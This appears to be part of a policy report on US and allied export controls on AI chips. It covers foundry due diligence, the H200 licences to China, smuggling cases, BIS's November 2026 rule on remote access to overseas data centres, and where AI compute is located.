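The Dutch government can control ASML's exports without a foreign direct product rule because the machines ship from Dutch territory. It let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and ASML has delivered none there. Since September 2023 the government has also required licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the previous generation. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither country's rules name China, but they were widely understood to be aimed at it.

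Taiwan licenses exports of what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list of companies that Taiwanese firms can't supply with these goods without a permit. The listing changed little in practice for TSMC, which had long since stopped supplying Huawei because of the American rule, but it allowed Taiwanese prosecutors to act without waiting for the US government.

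The United States and its allies haven't always agreed on how much to restrict. In 2023 the Dutch left two of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet models out of their controls. That October, BIS applied its own rules to the same models when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs, citing their American parts. ASML then needed the US government's permission to ship the machines from the Netherlands to those fabs. A year later the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing.

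BIS used a similar method in December 2024. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the extended rule on foreign-made machines because they had comparable controls, but it did not exempt Taiwan or South Korea. The main way for a government to keep Washington out of its companies' business is therefore to restrict about as much as Washington would. It can also be stricter. The Dutch could refuse a licence that BIS would grant, and the Americans would have no other supplier of EUV machines. Allowing a sale that BIS forbids is much harder, because the company would risk losing its American parts and customers.

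### The duty on foundries

In 2024 it came out that a Chinese design company had ordered the TSMC chips that ended up with Huawei, and US officials took this as a warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the agency's earlier guidance hadn't been enough. Since 2023 the agency had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance limit, and a customer could order a less powerful chip from the foundry and have a different company package it into a faster product. Some contracts forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and even a foundry that is allowed to analyse it can find it hard to tell how fast the finished chip will be.

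BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. A foundry must now presume that any processor made at about the 16-nanometre generation or finer is an advanced AI chip and needs a licence, wherever it is going. The foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets BIS's criteria for authorisation. It can also do so if the packaged chip is confirmed to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the foundry must package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm the count, or a company on BIS's approved list must do both. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a copy of it could not qualify by either packaging route.

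The agency chose these criteria because someone in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packager, without relying on the customer to be honest about what the chip is for. In November 2026 BIS tightened the duty again. Designers from outside a group of allied countries and Taiwan can no longer qualify as authorised and need BIS's individual approval. This immediately disrupts business for Israeli companies that don't have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

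TSMC must comply with this, but the requirement covers who the customers are and how large the chips are, so TSMC can meet it in full without knowing anything about how anyone will train a model.

### From refusals to conditions

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were close to a ban. A chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded limits on both its speed and its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with connections slow enough to avoid the licence requirement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips like this were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it dropped the connection limit and extended the licence requirement to more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips through neighbours. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a total processing performance (TPP) of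 about 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit then in force for a chip of its size. Applications to sell faster chips to Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial, so BIS had little reason to ask what a buyer would do in return for approval.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was a much more ambitious attempt. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes, it required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips fairly freely, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP up to 2027:

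790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

A country could get more chips through data-centre operators that BIS had approved, but those operators had to accept conditions on security and on who could use the machines. The largest operators also had to limit how much of their computing power they placed in any one country outside the top tier.

BIS also brought trained models into export law. It added to the control list the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose weights were not published. It also applied a foreign direct product rule to those weights. Such a model trained in Dubai on Nvidia chips would have counted as a product of those chips, and its owner would have needed American permission to send the weights to many other countries. No earlier export control had come closer to governing frontier training, but this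 one applied only to what happened to a model after training, so developers could still train any model they liked as long as they guarded its weights.

Allied governments and American AI companies objected to the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that extended licensing to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is good evidence of what officials believed they could lawfully demand, but no one knows whether a court would have agreed or whether foreign operators would have accepted the terms.

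### The H200 sales

Donald Trump's administration first tightened the controls on China by stopping sales of the H20 in April 2025. It allowed them again in July, and in August it agreed with Nvidia and AMD to take a share of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that China could also buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

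BIS set the terms in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the limit was evidently drawn around it, and Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, stayed far outside. To qualify, an exporter has to certify a long list of things:

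- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity needed for one.
- The total sent to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.
- No military or weapons programme will use the chips, either directly or over a network.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has told BIS about remote users from China and seven other places.

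If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This condition carries over thinking from the Diffusion Rule and shows that BIS is willing to include terms about trained models in its licensing policy. It is less clear whether BIS could check compliance inside a Chinese data centre.

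The payment also tested what the government can require in exchange for a licence. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge for a licence application. Moolenaar had already questioned whether the August arrangement was legal, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). For the H200, the government worked around these limits by charging an import duty. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan to America for testing before it sends them to China. The government collects the 25% duty when the chips enter the United States, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains.

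The number of chips involved became public only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to release the licensing data. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these four companies, all of which the Pentagon regards as linked to China's military, account for 31% of the approved chips. At 40% of peak speed, Tencent's share alone could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months.

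Not all of the approved chips were delivered, however. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, found large approved orders marked "not shipped" in the released documents. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Chinese regulators are partly responsible. When the sales were announced, they called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips they needed, and considered allowing imports only to companies that also bought Chinese chips. The 879,000 figure therefore measures what Washington was prepared to permit, and is a poor guide to how much computing power China gained.

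Congress has found it hard to influence these decisions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the licences contradict ECRA, in which Congress made it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that he pointed out the Justice Department had just called such chips "integral to modern military applications". But the statement of policy leaves the executive to judge which exports meet that test. In January 2026 the committee voted 42 to 2, with support from both parties, for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

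### Could a licence require safe training?

All these rules govern who gets chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes their aim as preserving the American lead in advanced chips and AI and slowing China's progress. BIS argues that China would use the chips to train models for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Under these rules, an approved buyer can train a model without safety testing, and an American developer with chips in Texas doesn't need an export licence.

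ECRA doesn't mention the safety of AI models, but it might still allow safety conditions on chip exports. Its stated purposes include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and BIS argued in its 2024 rule on memory chips that advanced AI could make such weapons easier for non-experts to develop. If BIS approved chips for a data centre in the Gulf on condition that developers there test whether their models help people make biological weapons before releasing them, the condition would serve a purpose named in the law. ECRA also lets BIS take any other action that is necessary to carry out the law and not otherwise prohibited. The Act exempts most of the agency's decisions from the usual requirements of public consultation and court review, so an exporter would have few ways to challenge one.

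The legal basis for a condition becomes weaker as the condition moves away from weapons and from the exported chip. For example, a duty to show that a model will obey its developers would need a longer argument about national security. BIS had also advised for years that providing computing power as a service is not an export, and it supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. Conditions on training would raise the same doubt about authority, since they too regulate what people do with a chip after it has arrived. A narrow safety condition with a clear link to weapons would probably survive a legal challenge, but a general one might not.

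No licence is publicly known to have carried such a condition. When BIS approved chips worth about $1 billion for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, the announced terms concerned security and reporting. ECRA keeps individual licences confidential, so an exception is possible. Mast's committee called its release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Act, and that release happened only because the committee's chair chose to use his power.

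### Smuggling and prosecutions

A licence requirement stops only those who apply or who fear the penalty. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the smuggling. If the middle estimate is right, the chips smuggled that year would have been enough for a frontier training run, though they would have been scattered among many buyers.

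The criminal cases are smaller. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At perhaps $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, a few per cent of the think tank's middle estimate for a year. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime there, so the charge was fraud, for allegedly lying to the suppliers about where the servers would go.

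Official sales and smuggling may also overlap. Mast's committee says that Nvidia, in its licence applications, asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for its sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Some members of Congress want chips to report their location, since BIS can't inspect every server room in Asia.

### Do the controls cost more than they achieve?

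Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Trump justified the H200 sales partly by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The argument has some merit, because Chinese companies have put far more effort into AI chips since 2022, and customers who can't buy from Nvidia need another supplier. But Chinese leaders had been trying to build an independent chip industry for decades before the controls. In August 2025, weeks after the United States let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators told state-backed projects to avoid the chip, and companies cancelled many of their orders. American sales can't do much to slow China's switch to its own chips if Beijing restricts imports.

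The controls still seem to hold back Chinese developers. A manager at SuperCloud, a Chinese cloud company, said in December 2025 that China's leading models still depended on Nvidia chips for training. In response to the substitution argument, Moolenaar proposed a compromise that would let American companies sell chips slightly better than the best China can make in quantity, with the limit rising as Chinese production improves. That would keep Nvidia in the market without giving Chinese developers much they couldn't get at home. It would also require BIS to know what Chinese fabs can produce, which is disputed. A bill listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances MATCH Act* would order the State Department to report on how effective the chip controls have been, so Congress evidently doesn't consider the question settled.

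The objection with the strongest evidence is that China can retaliate. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on memory and chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and factory machines. Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. Washington then made concessions on chips. It lifted a new restriction on selling chip-design software to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed sales of the H20 chip were part of the deal on magnets.

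In October 2025 China copied the American method by announcing what was in effect a foreign direct product rule for minerals. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. Within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce. China suspended the rule for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its Entity List to the listed companies' subsidiaries. Supporters of the American chip controls argue that China would use its hold on minerals anyway and that other countries can open mines and refineries. Both may be true, but a refinery takes years to build, and during those years the United States will have to defend each new chip control in negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets.

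The objection about lost revenue is easier to answer, at least for now, because Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone who wants them. The company wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025 after the H20 ban and lost its whole share of the Chinese market, and its executives argue that this money would have paid for research that keeps American chips ahead. But Tom's Hardware reports that, according to two people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain who spoke to Reuters, the company had given H200 production a lower priority to fill more profitable orders from American cloud companies and allied governments. As long as TSMC's capacity is the limit, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it can't sell in China to other buyers. The loss would become serious if demand elsewhere fell, or if Chinese developers got so used to Huawei's chips and software that they didn't want to come back.

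## Who has legal reach over data centres abroad

A Chinese developer that can't get a licence to buy Nvidia chips may still be able to rent them in Malaysia. The chips stay in a data centre in Johor while the developer's engineers log in from Beijing. BIS had not clearly forbidden this before November 2026. Several governments with different aims have some legal power over such a data centre.

### One building, several governments

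Suppose an American cloud company runs the site in Johor. Malaysia has power over the building because it stands on Malaysian territory, and the United States has power over the operator because it is an American company. US export rules also apply to the chips, and would still apply if a Malaysian company ran the site. The Chinese government can give orders to the customer in Beijing.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies the law on territory and nationality to data centres and warns that a valid legal claim doesn't amount to control, which also depends on a government's means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other states. An operator with contradictory orders from two governments will probably obey the one that can hurt it more. For a data centre in Malaysia, local police could cut the power the same day.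 American regulators are far away, but they can threaten the rest of the company's business, which for a large cloud company is worth far more than one site.

The United States and China already use nationality in this way for data, with laws that oblige their companies to hand it over on request even if the servers are in another country. Heim and colleagues proposed that operators play a similar role in AI rules by keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, checking what AI companies claim about it and cutting off those that break the law. The reach of such a duty would depend on how many of the world's data centres are run by operators from the country that imposes it.

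### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775, all outside the United States, in 123 countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it returned, and checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because few projects publish their chip counts, the team used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a proxy for computing capacity.

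| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of these projects but almost half by value. In 26 countries, American companies account for all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator. Chinese companies do so in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia.

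Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the 48% is an approximation. The largest uncertainty is the 36% of investment for which they found no operator. The American share would be 48% if American companies ran none of it and 84% if they ran all of it. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since an announcement would usually name Microsoft or Amazon if either were going to run the project. Other features of the study could bias it in either direction. The researchers searched for "sovereign" projects, which favours those that governments like to announce. The study includes planned sites that may never be built, and it has little on China, where the authorities publish less. It also lists Equinix as an operator by default. Equinix mostly rents space in its buildings to companies that install their own machines, so it could switch off the power but knows much less than a cloud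 company about who is using the chips.

Researchers at the University of Oxford, among them Vili Lehdonvirta, counted cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that customers can choose as one location. Cloud companies publish which chips they rent out in each region. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that the team had found AI chips for rent in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the regions with these chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, so American and Chinese companies together ran 95%. The companies' catalogues are firmer evidence than newspaper reports about planned investment, but they don't show whether a region has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The count also leaves out companies such as Meta that don't rent chips to the public. Richardson and colleagues object that its first version, from 2024, considered only which territory the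 chips were in and ignored the other grounds on which a state can claim power over them.

Epoch AI's figures give five American companies about 71% of the world's AI compute. This share does measure capacity, but it includes chips in the United States as well as abroad. The three counts have different units and gaps, but they all support the conclusion that a duty placed by Congress on American operators worldwide would cover most of the capacity that other countries could use for frontier training. A government that pays for a data centre on its own soil and hires an American company to run it therefore gains less independence than it may have expected.

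### How renting became a way around the controls

The first US attempt to control how operators abroad use their chips targeted Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power is not an export because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

The agency's later statements made this less clear. In October 2023 it began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It didn't explain whether a Malaysian company that bought chips to rent them to a Chinese one was buying them "for" that company. In May 2025, Mondaq reports, the agency made it a red flag to supply chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies, because the models could help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges the seller to make inquiries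 before going ahead, but it doesn't forbid the sale.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers in the National Law Review. The commentary attributes their rise partly to data centres that served Chinese customers and partly to smuggling. Import statistics can't separate the two, or show how many of the chips served non-Chinese customers.

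The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed International of Singapore, which operates data centres in Southeast Asia. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, took a controlling stake in 2023, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The Commerce and Justice departments began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was passing Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, carried out a site check and held interviews. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

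BIS released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List.

The US government hasn't publicly established that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The filing, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), refers to a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips. BIS can list a company on that basis without showing that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025, China denies that she was a spy, and in late November the Justice Department was still investigating. The listing leaves Megaspeed with the chips it already has. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* notes that the listing can cut off spare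 parts and software updates, which would gradually degrade the data centres, but the US government cannot switch them off.

The scandal probably explains the timing of the remote-access rule better than its content. Megaspeed is accused of moving chips to China, which was already illegal, while most of the new rule concerns chips that stay where they are. A 132-page document also takes longer than three days to write, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same subject in January. Commerce may also have needed pressure to act. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. Earlier that month, Treasury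 Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for not listing Megaspeed sooner.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main provision, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million TPP in total, on the export-control score for chip performance:

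12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s.

Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so for that chip the limit is lower:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, and a customer exceeds the limit with the fifth rack. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), so it will allow fewer chips with every new generation unless BIS raises it.

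The limit is far below frontier scale. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 52 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but they could pretrain a modest model like Reflection's Beam in about four months. Including the rest of the servers and the cooling, they draw roughly one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. BIS evidently wants to know about Chinese customers long before they rent enough computing power for a frontier run.

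Only the computing power that goes to these companies counts towards the limit. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a company from Beijing without a licence. If it then rents the company another 100 at a second site, whether it needs a licence depends on whether the sites are "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether to keep Chinese customers' computing power separate from everyone else's.

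An operator could try to stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among unconnected sites. That would work for answering users' requests or running small experiments, but a large training run needs constant communication between chips, so any group of sites that could support one would probably count as linked. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten operators and connect them itself, and each operator would see only its own 700.

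BIS made the seller responsible for most of the checking. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller can no longer avoid it by not asking. The seller has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight adds that the inquiry also covers whom the customers are working for, so a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners matters if it rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

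If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit after its chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. For those already doing so when the rule came out, the deadline to get a licence is 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that those who miss it "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but hasn't received an answer by the deadline.

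BIS reviews applications case by case and hasn't published its criteria. Exporters don't need a licence if the chips serve only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank videos or products, and they report the arrangement. This will help shops and social media companies, but the same chips could train a language model at night. BIS therefore requires that the system do nothing else, though only the operator can check this.

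The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 B200s in Texas without triggering it. The US government has far more power over a building in Texas than over one in Johor and could act against the customer by other means, but it has no equivalent licence requirement for domestic data centres.

### Five more countries and the foundries

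To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed one. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS, when reviewing applications for these five countries, considers how good each country's own export controls are and how well its officials cooperate. A Malaysian company's chances of getting the chips therefore depend partly on what its government does.

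A seller needs no licence under this part if the recipient in one of the five countries has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The seller only has to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, products and quantities. This exemption doesn't cover the limit on Chinese customers, so Microsoft's data centre in Johor needs a licence to serve them above 12 million TPP, as a Malaysian operator's would. But Microsoft can get new chips there without waiting for BIS, while a local competitor can't. Over a few years this will probably increase the American share of data centres in Southeast Asia, and with it the share that the US government can regulate through the operator.

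The rule also closes a route through the foundries, by which a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent chips might have its own design made abroad, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore. Advanced processors are presumed to be AI chips, and BIS has now removed two of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers that are located in, or have a parent in, China, the other countries that already needed licences, or the five new ones. Most of these designers need approval or authorisation from BIS before TSMC can make their advanced chips without a licence, even if the chips are slow. Foundries have to check the location and the parent separately, so a subsidiary in an allied country is still restricted if its parent is in Shanghai.

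The rule was in force as of 1 December, the date of Holland & Knight's analysis. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which applies immediately but may still change. The agency is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is none of these in the ordinary sense, and BIS used to say so. It now calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", arguing that a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies achieves little if they can use the same chips over the internet.

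That is a good argument for the policy, but it doesn't show that Congress has authorised it. Congress has probably authorised some parts of the rule but not others. BIS has a strong legal basis for acting when a seller ships new chips to a data centre knowing that they are for Chinese customers, because the shipment is an export and BIS has restricted exports for particular uses for decades.

BIS's position is weaker for chips that are already in place. If an operator in Johor signs a contract with a company in Beijing, no chip moves and the owner stays the same. BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations define as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. A court would have to decide whether renting time on a machine to a new customer changes the machine's end user, and BIS's earlier advice would be evidence that it doesn't. WilmerHale also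 notes that BIS never identifies which prohibition an existing data centre would violate by continuing without a licence after the 90 days. The sanction BIS names, "future export restrictions", avoids the problem because BIS can refuse the operator its next chips without proving that the service was illegal.

BIS's most doubtful claim, made in the preamble, is that the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. This test has no minimum size. If a site with 600 H100s rented 400 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips would total about 6.3 million TPP, well under 12 million, but they would make up 67% of the site's computing power. On BIS's reading, the seller needed a licence in 2024, even though the agency hadn't explained the rule in those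 terms. BIS advises companies that needed a licence but didn't get one to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims contestable, and the National Law Review mocks the idea of a ban that existed for three years without anyone noticing. A company that followed BIS's published advice would have a strong defence that it had no fair warning.

Congress could end the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported and which would add remote access through cloud services to the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it hadn't become law by 18 November. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Opponents of the rule can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power. Supporters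 can reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they think they have, so that they don't have to defend it in court.

Courts can't review most export-control decisions in the usual way, so an operator is most likely to challenge BIS's authority over the service as a defence against a fine. Until then, most operators will probably comply, because getting Nvidia's next generation of chips matters more to them than winning that challenge.

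### What Malaysia and the UAE can still require

Malaysia keeps all the powers of a state over its own territory. It can refuse a building permit, stop chips at customs, tax the operator, inspect the site or close it. It has begun to use some of these powers on AI chips. Since July 2025 exporters have needed a Malaysian permit to send American AI chips out of the country, and in November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures to spot a site that had imported 10,000 chips but was using only enough electricity for 2,000.

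Malaysia could use the same powers to regulate training. Parliament could require every developer that trains a large model in Malaysia to test it for dangerous capabilities, and police could enforce this against an American operator as easily as against a local one. A foreign developer might train in Thailand instead. Moving is expensive once the owner has filled a data centre with chips, so Malaysia has more power over the data centre then than while several countries are competing for the investment.

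Malaysia can't guarantee the supply of chips, and it can't easily shield operators from BIS. If it forbade them to give their customers' details to a foreign agency, much as the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, the operators couldn't answer their suppliers' questions. The suppliers would then be presumed to know of a forbidden use and wouldn't send the next shipment. BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists import restrictions and tighter licensing among the possible responses, so a host government that protected its data centres could put its other trade with the United States at risk.

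The United Arab Emirates has negotiated better terms. Under changes that BIS made in July 2026 and kept in the November rule, most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will grant one. No licence is needed if the recipient and all the users are on BIS's list of pre-approved companies. For Malaysia, BIS has promised only case-by-case review. According to a footnote in Legal 500, the Emirati terms don't override the controls on particular uses, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi would still need a separate licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

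### Taking other countries' rules

Governments from India to the European Union have described data centres on their own territory as a matter of sovereignty, arguing that a country without compute has to accept whatever rules the countries with compute make. The November rule illustrates their argument. BIS chose the five countries, the limit of 12 million TPP and the exemption for American companies, and a company in Kuala Lumpur that disagrees can submit a comment like anyone else. A Malaysian operator may have to turn down a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve, and neither of them can vote out the officials responsible.

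Richardson and colleagues don't dispute the complaint, but they doubt the usual remedy. If an American company runs the new data centre, the host country has paid for chips that the US government can regulate through the operator. They suggest that such a country might do better to spend the money on AI applications or workforce training, or to negotiate with the foreign companies for influence over how they run the site. Using a local operator would remove the US claim based on the operator's nationality, but a local operator would have less experience and probably charge more. It would still need chips subject to US controls, and in the five countries it would now need a licence for them. The US claim over the chips would end only if they were made without American technology, and BIS warns that using Huawei's chips, the most obvious alternative, may break US law.

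A country can also regulate AI without owning any chips by setting conditions on access to its market, as the European Union does. Most developers would rather comply than give up so many customers. This approach suits the EU, India or Brazil, whose markets are too large to ignore, but it gives little power to a country such as Namibia or Laos, which a developer could leave with almost no loss. Small countries might get further by acting together. The four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list all belong to ASEAN, and together they host enough data centres that a common rule on training would be hard to avoid. But as long as each negotiates separately with Washington for chips, any one of them can hope to get the UAE's terms by being more cooperative than its neighbours.

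## How electricity supply decides where training happens and what energy authorities can require

A data center in Malaysia or Texas can't train models until it has enough electricity to run its chips, and many developers now find it harder to get power quickly than to pay for it. Utilities, grid operators and state agencies therefore strongly influence where frontier training happens, but they have much less influence over how developers train, because their legal powers concern reliability, cost and pollution.

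### Where the compute is

Epoch AI uses customs records and production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. By the count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. (This counts chips by location, unlike the 71% that five American companies own.)

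*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), gives similar shares for 2025: about three-quarters in the United States, 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. The Chinese share is probably the least certain, because customs records don't reliably show how many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

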